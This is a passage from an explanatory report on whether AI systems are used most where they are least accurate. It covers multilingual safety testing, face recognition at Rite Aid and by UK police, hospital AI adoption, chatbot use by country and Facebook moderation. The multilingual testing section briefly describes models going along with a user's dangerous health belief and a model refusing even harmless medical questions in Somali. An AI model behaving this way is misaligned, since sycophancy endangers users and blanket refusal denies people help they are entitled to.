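Differences between dialects of English also matter. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites evidence that speech recognition works less well for some dialects than for others, and reports that in two small language models, stating an identity affected refusals differently from writing in a dialect. A speech recogniser's mistakes usually show up on the screen, but people who get a vaguer answer than someone else would have can't see the difference, so they have less reason to stop using the chatbot.

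### Safety tests outside English

Developers also test whether a model responds safely to dangerous requests or to people in distress. Most of these tests are in English too. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found a significant and growing gap in research between English and other languages, including those with plenty of digital text.

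Evaluations of the most severe risks are especially concentrated in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, and warns that a model may behave differently in other languages. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

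The position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* argues that even when developers invest in a language, safety measures often arrive later than new abilities and are less thorough, with translated data, fewer human raters and less testing. If so, the rising scores in Yoruba and Swahili make the shortage of safety tests more serious, because people are more likely to rely on a model that answers well in their language, and its harmful answers will be more fluent and convincing.

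MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* reports on a study in which Welo Data tested 10 models in 79 languages and concluded that safety protections do not carry over reliably from one language to another. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The study used 210,000 pairs of models and prompts, or about 270 prompts for each model in each language if they were evenly spread. Those prompts covered several kinds of harm, so the results for any one kind of harm in one language could be quite imprecise.

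Translating more of the existing tests would leave some failures undetected. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) notes that multilingual safety tests generally check whether a model refuses a harmful request, and so miss cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous belief. Suppose someone writes that they have replaced their insulin with a herbal tea and asks how to brew it. A safe model has to contradict them, but a count of refusals would not record whether it did. A model that refused everything in Somali, including harmless questions about medicine, would also score perfectly on such a count. To detect that, testers need to include harmless requests as well as dangerous ones in each language and report the two error rates separately.

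## Records of whose faces are scanned and searched

Laboratory tests measure error rates for each group, but each group's share of the people scanned or searched has to be worked out from operators' records of which shops have cameras, where the police set up theirs, and whose pictures officers submit for a search. Few operators publish these records, and most of those available give the number of sites or alerts but not the ethnicity of the people scanned.

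### Rite Aid's choice of stores

The clearest documented case is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Its software compared shoppers on camera with a database of tens of thousands of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, and sent alerts to employees' phones. In a court complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged that about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest racial or ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest.

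Suppose the chain had 1,000 stores and put face recognition in 100 of them. On those percentages, 40 of the 800 stores in White areas (5%) and 60 of the 200 stores elsewhere (30%) would have it. A store outside the White areas was therefore about six times as likely to scan its customers.

When choosing where to scan faces, Rite Aid gave priority to what it called "urban" areas and to stores along public transport routes. Most of the chosen stores were in and around cities such as New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit. Neither criterion mentions race, and a comparison with the chain's other city stores might show that location explains the whole difference. That would matter for judging the company's motives, but it would not change who was scanned. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never considered which groups its criteria would affect.

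According to the complaint, the software gave each match a confidence score, which employees generally did not see. Low-scoring alerts were more often false, and the FTC alleges that alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in White areas. It makes no such allegation about Latino areas, although these count towards the 60%.

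If the allegations are right, Rite Aid used face recognition most in the kinds of places where its alerts were least reliable. But nobody can calculate the error rates for each group, because Rite Aid did not test the software and its employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Even a complete record would give only the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of shoppers wrongly flagged. For example, two stores might each scan 10,000 innocent shoppers. In the first store, 20 of 50 alerts are false, and in the second, 6 of 10 are false. Alerts are less reliable in the second store (60% false against 40%), but innocent shoppers in the first are more than three times as likely to be flagged.

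It is also unclear how much the software was to blame. One picture that employees in the Bronx added to the database produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, nearly 5% of the chain's total for that period. More than 99% of those alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles, and employees marked every one they checked as a bad match. The mix of people in the database may have mattered too. If stores in Black and Asian areas supplied most of the pictures, shoppers there were more likely to resemble someone in the database.

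The FTC's complaint presents only its side of the case, and no court tested the allegations because the case was settled. The allegation about store locations is the stronger of the two because anyone with a list of stores and census data could check it. In the allegation about alerts, the FTC does not state how large the difference was or what counted as a low score.

### Where London's police scan

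Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition by March 2026, according to POST, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses it most. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) counts 23 deployments in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology.

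Most deployments take place in crime hotspots. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the force lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if it scores in the top 25% for its command area, one of the districts into which the force divides London. Under the policy, the force may also consider intelligence, "operational experience" and whether crime is rising.

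Because the force ranks hexagons within each command area, every part of London has hotspots. The rule therefore can't explain why Westminster had 75 deployments between 2020 and 2025 and Barnet had one. Those numbers depend on which of the eligible places the police chose and how often they returned.

The hotspot rule could create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing if arrests made with the cameras raised an area's crime score. Garbett writes that officers told her arrests do not affect the score, which depends on crimes committed in the area. When she published her report, she was still waiting for written confirmation.

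City Hall Greens, the Green group on the London Assembly, compared the 2024 sites with census data. Their analysis, published as the London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place* (2025), found that 92 of the 180 deployments (51%) were in areas with a larger share of Black residents than London as a whole. That may be disproportionate, because a few areas with very high shares of Black residents raise the London average, so fewer than half of all areas are likely to exceed it. A proper comparison would need the share of London's areas, or of its hotspots, that are above the average.

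Garbett's later analysis classifies wards by their share of White residents instead. In 2025, 145 deployments were in wards where that share was below the London average and 86 were in wards where it was above. Subtracting these from her totals since 2020 gives 118 and 94 for the earlier years, so wards with a below-average share of White residents went from 56% of deployments to 63%.

Both analyses count deployments and residents, but who gets scanned depends on who walks past the cameras. A van outside a busy station scans far more people than one on a quiet high street, and many of them live elsewhere. Westminster has the most deployments per resident of any borough, but its crowds include commuters and tourists. The Greens also had only approximate locations. The resident population will be an even poorer guide to who is scanned as fixed cameras spread through central London. According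 to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), over 470,000 people passed the fixed cameras in a six-month trial in Croydon, and the force planned to install more in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Met's policy was lawful, but it did not decide who is scanned most. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants argued mainly that the policy gave officers too much discretion. They raised concerns about ethnic minority areas but did not make discrimination a separate ground of challenge. The court also refused to admit expert reports on the geographical reach of the scanning because they were not relevant to the legal question.

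### Eight of ten false alerts

In the year to September 2025, the Met carried out 203 deployments and scanned more than 3.1 million faces. POST reports that 2,067 of the resulting 2,077 alerts were correct. The other ten were false, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that eight of those involved Black people. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. The Met replied that the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant.

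The sample is small. If the ten alerts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the share of false alerts that involve Black people runs from about 44% to 97%. Whether that shows an imbalance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. The table shows what the ten alerts would mean for several possible shares. The last column gives the chance that at least eight of the ten would involve Black people if the false alert rate were the same for everyone.

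| Black share of faces scanned | False alerts per million Black faces | False alerts per million other faces | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 19 | 0.7 | 0.0004% |
| 25% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.04% |
| 40% | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.2 | 1.3 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 68% |

The first row uses the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census. The Met's reply is right only if Black people made up at least 44% of the faces scanned. Even Thornton Heath in Croydon, which City Hall Greens cited for its large Black population, is only 40.1% Black. The crowds near the cameras may differ from the residents, but the difference would have to be large across the whole city for eight out of ten to be unremarkable.

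An imbalance would not prove that the software is worse at telling Black people apart, because the watchlists may contain a disproportionate number of Black people. The force would need to publish the make-up of both the crowds and the watchlists to distinguish between the two explanations.

False alerts are rare for every group in the table. There were ten in 3.1 million faces scanned, or about one in 310,000. Mansfield's test of the same company's software implied a rate of about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The Met now uses a stricter threshold, typically 0.64 instead of the 0.6 in that test, which probably explains part of the difference. Some false alerts could also go unrecognised.

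A later statement, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports 12 false alerts "last year" from more than three million faces, but gives no ethnic breakdown. The Met can't look up the ethnicity of everyone scanned, because the system deletes the data of people who don't match. Other operators' records have the same gap. For example, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), which covers three days of scanning at the port of Holyhead in Wales, gives the number of faces scanned (2,038), the number of people on the watchlist (1,942), the threshold and the number of incorrect alerts, but has no column for ethnicity. Observers could estimate a group's share of the faces scanned by counting passers-by at a sample of deployments, and even a rough count would show whether that share was nearer 15% or 50%.

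### Scans that officers choose to make

Police in South Wales also use face recognition on their phones. An officer photographs someone and the software searches custody pictures and other databases. Because the officer chooses each person, the force can record who was scanned. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Of those scanned, 24% were from ethnic minorities, compared with 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested.

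Per head of population, people from ethnic minorities were about four times as likely as White people to be scanned. Relative to arrests, they were about two and a half times as likely. With only 271 scans, chance could move the 24% by about 5 percentage points either way, but it would still be well above 11%. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

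This is better evidence of unequal exposure than the London analyses, because it is a count of the people scanned. It is weak evidence that use is heaviest where accuracy is lowest, because the phones use NEC's software, which ranked the right person first every time in Mansfield's test with still photographs. But the test was run without a threshold and with good pictures, so it doesn't rule out false matches when an officer photographs somebody who isn't in the database.

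### The stricter threshold that police reversed

According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Physical Laboratory found in September 2024 that the Police National Database's facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. In response, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting matches. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

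Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had greatly reduced the bias, but said it had made the searches much less useful.

The value of those lost leads depends on how many were correct. We can only estimate this roughly, because the council's thresholds are not public. Suppose they performed like 0.9 and 0.8 in the laboratory's test, where the stricter threshold found about 92% of the people in the database with no false matches and the looser one found 99%. If 14% of searches returned a match at the stricter threshold, only about 15% of all searches were for somebody in the database. Of the 42 extra searches per 100 that returned a result at the looser threshold, about one would have returned a correct match, and the other 41 would have returned only the wrong people.

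Police often have blurred pictures, and with these a strict threshold would miss many more of the right people, so many of the lost leads could have been correct. To find out, forces would need to follow up a sample of the searches that returned a match only at the looser threshold and record how many led to the right person.

The reversal fits the mechanism in which a buyer keeps using a system because its errors mostly harm other people. The forces gained leads, while people wrongly suggested as suspects bore the risk. But police sometimes reduce their use of a system in response to errors. Essex Police paused its live scanning after identifying risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

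Police chiefs had known for over a year about bias in facial recognition searches of the national database when the regulator, the ICO, learned of it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the ICO said it had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### What the inspectors found

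The Home Office then asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting, describes the results, which the inspectorate published in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and that they needed other evidence before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

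These findings weaken the usual defence that human checks stop the software's errors from doing harm. If officers accept the same proportion of false matches in every group without further enquiry, a group with ten times as many false matches will have ten times as many wrongful follow-ups. The checks reduce that ratio only if officers reject a larger share of the false matches in that group.

UK police made 291,341 searches of stored pictures in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp sells face comparison software and attributes both numbers to the inspectorate. POST's figure for 2024 was 252,798 searches, so annual use rose by about 15%. The 74% may include searches of other databases, so it may not be comparable with the 56% and 14% in the council's documents. Still, most of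 these searches probably did not use a threshold as strict as the one police abandoned.

CaraComp also reports that police do not always log their use of face recognition. This affects estimates of each group's share of searches as well as accountability. Suppose police make 1,000 searches, half of them for Black suspects, but log 90% of searches for White suspects and 60% of those for Black suspects. The log would contain 750 searches, only 40% of them for Black suspects. An analyst who combined the log with accurate error rates would underestimate both Black people's share of searches and the overall error rate.

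### Searches and wrongful arrests in the United States

Detroit's police have published the race of the people in their probe images. In June 2020, Vice reported that 68 of their 70 searches so far that year were for Black people, in a city where nearly four in five residents are Black. Politico reported in October 2023 that nearly all of about 15 searches in New Orleans in the previous year had been for Black people, who make up just under three in five residents there. Both counts are small and several years old. They also depend on which crimes the police investigate and which of those leave a usable picture, so each city's population is only a rough comparison. A better comparison would be the race of suspects in similar cases where the police had a picture but did not run a search.

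US immigration agents also photograph people and search for their faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in 2025. As in South Wales, an agent decides whom to scan, so the total number of scans would not be enough to calculate exposure shares. That would require the ethnicity or nationality of everyone scanned, including people the agents then let go.

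By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a face match, most of them Black. These cases show that false matches can lead to arrest, but they can't give an error rate, because the number of searches for each group is unknown. Suppose six of eight wrongful arrests involve one group. If that group accounts for half of all searches, its rate of wrongful arrests per search is three times everyone else's. The rates are equal if it accounts for 75% of searches, and its rate is a third of everyone else's if it accounts for 90%.

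Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, whose wrongful arrests are the three best known in Detroit, are all Black. If Black people made up 97% of searches throughout, as they did in early 2020, and each search was equally likely to lead to a wrongful arrest regardless of race, there would be a 91% chance that all three would be Black (0.97³). The three arrests are therefore no evidence that the software was less accurate for Black people in Detroit. But Black residents would still suffer nearly all the wrongful arrests, because the police would be searching almost exclusively for Black suspects.

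The count of wrongful arrests is also incomplete. Most known cases became public through lawsuits or journalism. Defendants may never learn that a face search led to their arrest, and some innocent people plead guilty. Some kinds of case may also be more likely to become public, so the ethnic mix of the known victims may differ from that of all victims.

Many people whom the software misidentifies are never arrested. In February 2024, London's cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They held him for 30 minutes, according to Garbett. A count of wrongful arrests would omit him. As of November 2025, UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people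 officers had questioned because of a false match.

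## Records of where clinical and language models are used

Police could, in principle, count every face search by the ethnicity of the person pictured. Public figures on the use of clinical and language models are less detailed. Hospital surveys count hospitals, and AI companies mostly publish users or messages by country. These figures give some idea of where use is heavy, though that depends on how "heavy" is defined.

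### Volume, use per head and dependence

Total volume is the number of uses that fall on a group, and it determines the group's exposure share. Use per head is that number divided by the group's population. Dependence is the proportion of uses for which the person has no accessible human alternative. The table uses invented figures for medical questions asked of a chatbot to show how these measures can conflict.

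| Country | People | Questions a year | Questions per head | No clinician within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20 million | 20 million | 1.0 | 2% |
| Middle-income | 200 million | 40 million | 0.2 | 10% |
| Poor | 30 million | 3 million | 0.1 | 60% |

Total use of the chatbot is highest in the middle-income country, use per person is highest in the rich country, and dependence on it is highest in the poor country. If the chatbot is least accurate in the poor country's language, the claim that use is heaviest where accuracy is lowest is true only when use is measured by dependence.

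Volume is the only one of the three that enters the deployment-weighted error. Dependence affects how much harm a mistake does, because someone who can phone a nurse may catch a wrong answer. It also makes a right answer more valuable, as in tuberculosis screening where radiologists are scarce.

### Poorer hospitals use models less and check them less

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used 2023 data from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for example to score patients' risk of deteriorating. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had done so for bias. About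 a quarter of all US hospitals therefore used predictive models without a local accuracy check (65% × 39%), and 36% used them without a local bias check (65% × 56%).

The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, describes a growing divide between richer and poorer hospitals. Hospitals with high operating margins, members of larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test models locally. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, rural hospitals and hospitals serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all.

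Because of these two differences, a patient at a poorly funded hospital could be less likely to be scored by a model but more likely to be scored by an unchecked one. Suppose 80% of well-funded hospitals use a model and 75% of those hospitals check it, while 55% of poorly funded hospitals use one and 45% of those check it. Then 20% of the well-funded hospitals use an unchecked model (80% × 25%), compared with 30% of the poorly funded ones (55% × 55%). Whether this holds in practice depends on the sizes of the two differences.

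Evaluation has since become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals with machine learning models in these systems, the share that evaluated all or most of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that evaluated all or most of them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. The US government's health technology office (ASTP, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI within their records system in 2023 and 71% did in 2024. Use remained lower at small, rural and independent hospitals.

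*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) is the newest follow-up. In the 2025 survey, 69% of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country, used predictive AI, and another 12% used only generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes. The table shows the percentage-point difference in adoption between hospitals with and without each characteristic, holding the other characteristics in the statistical model constant.

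| Hospital characteristic | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a health system | +24.4 | +16.3 |
| Uses Epic's electronic records | +21.0 | +20.2 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| In the most deprived fifth of areas | −6.0 | −5.5 |
| Critical access hospital (small and rural) | −8.2 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Unpaid care in the top fifth | +3.9 | −1.2 (not significant) |
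| Medicaid share in the top fifth | +0.6 (not significant) | −0.3 (not significant) |

Hospitals with a heavy burden of unpaid care were slightly more likely to use predictive models, and treating many Medicaid patients made no clear difference, so not every sign of poverty goes with less AI. Whether a hospital belonged to a health system and which records supplier it used mattered much more than how deprived its area was.

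The 6-point gap for deprived areas may understate the difference their residents experience, because it compares hospitals of similar size, membership and finances. If hospitals in deprived areas are more often small, independent and short of money, the unadjusted gap will be wider.

The hospital surveys give some evidence against the hypothesis when use is measured per head, but they count hospitals rather than patients. Hospitals with more than 400 beds make up only 12% of the total, and each counts the same as one with 25 beds. The surveys also don't measure how many patients a model scores, what the local checks found or how error rates differ between groups. Richwine and colleagues do not report on local checks at all.

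A model may work well at a hospital that hasn't checked it; Epic's sepsis model did best at a safety-net hospital. Requiring every hospital to check its models would also help the smallest ones less than it might seem, because they see too few cases to measure error rates by group unless they pool their results.

### Use of chatbots by country

*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains how Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who have used any generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft starts with anonymous data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The estimate probably depends more on this adjustment in countries where most people go online with a phone that runs no Microsoft software.

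The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft (2026), the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, and the latest figures from a Chinese news report by IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
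| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

People in the North are nearly twice as likely as people in the South to use generative AI. The gap in percentage points has widened, but the ratio has barely changed.

Roughly two in three people who use generative AI live in the Global South, although any one person there is less likely to use it. This share can be estimated from the usage rates, because the world rate is the average of the North's and South's rates, weighted by population. In the second quarter of 2026, the world rate was 2.6 points above the South's, and the North's was 12.6 points above the South's, so the North must have about 21% of the people (2.6 / 12.6). The South's 79% of the people then account for about 68% of the users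 (0.79 × 16.2 / 18.8).

That doesn't mean most use is where models are weakest, because the South includes most of Latin America, and leading models score almost as well in Spanish as in English. Microsoft's measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once in the period the same as someone who uses one all day.

In Anthropic's figures, a country can have high total use of Claude but low use per person. Anthropic's index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person across the countries in the index. In the September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Because of its large population, India was still among the five countries with the most total use in the January 2026 report, alongside the United States, Japan, the UK and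 South Korea.

Both reports link use to income. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us? (2026)* disputes the January report's statement that GDP per head explains uneven adoption well. It also objects to a *Financial Times* headline saying that Anthropic had warned of deeper inequality, a claim it says the research doesn't really support. Even if income predicts use, that doesn't show whether accuracy also affects use. Rich countries tend to have well-served languages as well as money for subscriptions, so the same correlation would appear if people were avoiding a chatbot that worked badly for them. Comparing speakers of two languages within one country, at similar incomes, would help separate the explanations.

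### Growth in poorer countries

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and other economists inside and outside OpenAI, estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and finds faster growth in lower-income countries. According to OpenAI, growth rates in the lowest-income countries were more than four times those in the highest-income countries by May 2025.

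Use can grow faster in a poor country than in a rich one even as the gap between them widens. If use rises from 1% to 4% of people in a poor country and from 30% to 40% in a rich one, it has grown by 300% in the poor country and 33% in the rich one, but the gap has widened from 29 to 36 percentage points.

OpenAI's newer updates rank countries by messages per person. OpenAI reported that many of the largest rises in rank in the first quarter of 2026 were outside the most established markets. In the second quarter, it reported, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest, and use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa than elsewhere. Ranks don't show how far apart countries are, so a country can rise ten places on a tiny change if its neighbours in the ranking are close together. The first-quarter figures also exclude business and education subscriptions, which probably makes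 use in rich countries look smaller than it is.

A group's share of users can also differ from its share of messages. Search Engine Journal, summarising OpenAI's data, reports that people send about 50% more messages a day after six months on ChatGPT. Suppose half of all users are newcomers in poorer countries who send 10 messages a day, and the other half are established users in richer countries who send 15. The newcomers would make up 50% of users but send 40% of messages. Some of the 50% rise may also occur because people whom the chatbot serves badly are more likely to have left by then.

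### Use in Nigeria is not use in Yoruba

Usage figures by country give little information about which languages people use. Many people in Nigeria and India write to chatbots in English, either because they prefer it or because the answers are better. If they choose English for the better answers, poor accuracy in Yoruba would reduce the use of Yoruba without reducing the use of chatbots in Nigeria.

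OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that, among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage growth in users since July 2023. Anthropic publishes no score for any of the three. This is some of the clearest evidence that use is spreading into languages for which developers publish few test results, although it doesn't show that accuracy in those languages is low.

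OpenAI assigns each user the language they use in the most messages. If a thousand Nigerians each write 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Yoruba, OpenAI counts a thousand English speakers and no Yoruba speakers. Counting messages instead would put Yoruba at 40%. Assigning one language per user probably undercounts languages that people mix with English, including many of the languages with the lowest scores.

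Outsiders can count messages in public collections of conversations, but the people who use the chatbots in these collections are unusual. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT, gathered by offering free access to people who agreed to share what they wrote. About half of the exchanges are in English, and roughly an eighth each are in Chinese and Russian. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, so people there had an extra reason to use a free public copy. Chinese and Russian probably make up much smaller shares of ChatGPT's ordinary traffic.

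The table lists the available usage figures for five languages and the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on translated exam questions, relative to its English score. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Language | Share of *WildChat* | Claude use per head in one country | Score relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | About 1/2 | 2.9 (Canada) | 100% |
| Russian | About 1/8 | — | — |
| Hindi | — | 0.27 (India) | 99.4% |
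| Yoruba | — | 0.2 (Nigeria) | 98.5% |
| Burmese | — | — | — |

Among the three languages with both a country figure and a score, use per head falls as the score falls, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Three points are very weak evidence, particularly because the country figures cover every language spoken in each country and are more than a year older than the scores. Burmese has no figure in any column, although it is one of the three fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT. Calculating a deployment-weighted error across languages would require message shares and error rates from the same product and period, which the companies that run chatbots are best placed to produce.

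### What people would do without the chatbot

Dependence is the hardest of the three measures to find in the records, because a log of messages doesn't include the alternatives a user had. Researchers can study what people use chatbots for, but this is only weak evidence of how much they depend on them. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* analysed conversations with a widely available free chatbot and found that schooling was the most common use in most countries, particularly low-income ones, and that leisure use rose with income. Schooling includes conversations with pupils who may depend heavily on the chatbot because they have no textbook and their class is overcrowded, as well as with pupils who may only want to finish their homework sooner.

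The time of a conversation is not a much better guide. Anthropic (2026) reports that medical questions to Claude become more common at weekends, when many doctors' surgeries are closed. Free time explains this at least as well as being unable to reach a doctor, because requests for emotional support and investment advice also increase at weekends, and the shift away from work is largest in high-income countries.

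More detailed records exist for some poorer countries. A study with nearly the same title as Chatterji and colleagues' *How people use ChatGPT* collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, from December 2022 to February 2026. Researchers could use these histories to look for people who begin in a local language, get poor answers and switch to English. They would still miss people who stopped using ChatGPT, unless the study also recruited former users.

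The simplest remedy would be for chatbot companies to ask a random sample of users, after a medical or legal question, whom else they could have consulted that day and whether they meant to check the answer. The hospital survey could also include a question on whether a specialist is usually on duty when a model raises an alert. Combining the replies with error rates would show whether the people with the fewest alternatives get the worst answers, which figures on volume and use per head can't show.

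### How Facebook divided its moderation effort

Facebook uses AI classifiers and human moderators to remove or demote harmful posts. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 give a rare view of how a company divided this work between countries. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), in a 2020 summary, 84% of the company's efforts against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the "Rest of World", a category that included India, France and Italy.

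Other accounts of the documents give a slightly different split. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that grades technology companies on human rights, reports that 87% of the budget for combating misinformation went to the US. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that 13% of staff hours on misinformation went to countries outside the US, where about 90% of Facebook's users lived. By these figures, the company devoted about 60 times as much effort per user in the US as elsewhere (87/10 divided by 13/90). With the 84% figure, the ratio is about 47.

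These numbers cover only the moderation of misinformation, and 2020 was a US election year. A Facebook spokesman told *The New York Times* that the numbers exclude third-party fact-checking organisations, most of which worked outside the US. Because doubling a team doesn't halve its mistakes, effort is also a poor measure of accuracy.

Still, other parts of the documents suggest that moderation was worse where Facebook put in less effort. The National Endowment for Democracy notes that the company had not deployed some tools, such as classifiers that detect worrying posts in local languages, to "at-risk countries" like Ethiopia. Without a classifier, automatic detection misses every harmful post, a false negative rate of 100%. It also produces no false positives, so an evaluation that looked only at wrongly removed posts would find no problem. People could still report posts by hand, but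 CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* reports that in January 2021 the company had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages.

By volume, the leaked percentages fit the hypothesis better than anything in the chatbot data, since about nine in ten users lived in the countries that shared the small remainder of the moderation effort. This doesn't show that every one of those countries had worse moderation than the US, because the figures group France and Somalia together under "Rest of World".

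The 2020 split is probably out of date. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which removed part of the American effort. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to publish, for each official EU language, how many moderators they have and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The rule covers Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Amharic or Pashto, which have tens of millions each.

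## Field studies in populations that earlier tests left out

A test on stored scans or exam questions measures only the software's error rate. In a clinic or classroom, someone also has to get the software working, read its output and decide whether to act on it. Without the software, the patient or pupil would have received some other help. A field study can observe all of this together, in the people affected.

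A benchmark can compare a system's error rates for two groups. A field study with a control group can also estimate how much the system helps each group:

benefit to a group = error rate without the system − error rate with the system

The error rate "with the system" is the error rate of staff and software working together. A group can have a higher error rate than another group and still benefit more from the system, as with the rural clinic that has no specialist.

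### When the alternative is worse

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. In Thailand's screening programme, nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed software that reads such pictures within minutes and trained it mostly on photographs from the United States and India.

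Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the software on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists who read the same photographs detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The software had detected 97% of cases in an earlier test on stored Thai photographs, so its accuracy may have dropped in the field, although the earlier test used a broader definition of disease. The field study had no control group, so it can't show whether fewer patients lost their sight.

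Results like these are the best argument for using a system on people its developers did not have in mind. But a tool that improves on the present service may be a poor purchase if the same money would pay for something better, such as another nurse. A clinic that buys the tool may also stop trying to recruit a specialist, and the tool will then keep looking good because it is still being compared with having no specialist.

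The argument also depends on the benefit going to the people harmed by the errors. Face recognition at Rite Aid gave innocent customers little benefit and put them at a new risk of being wrongly accused.

### Photographs the software could not read

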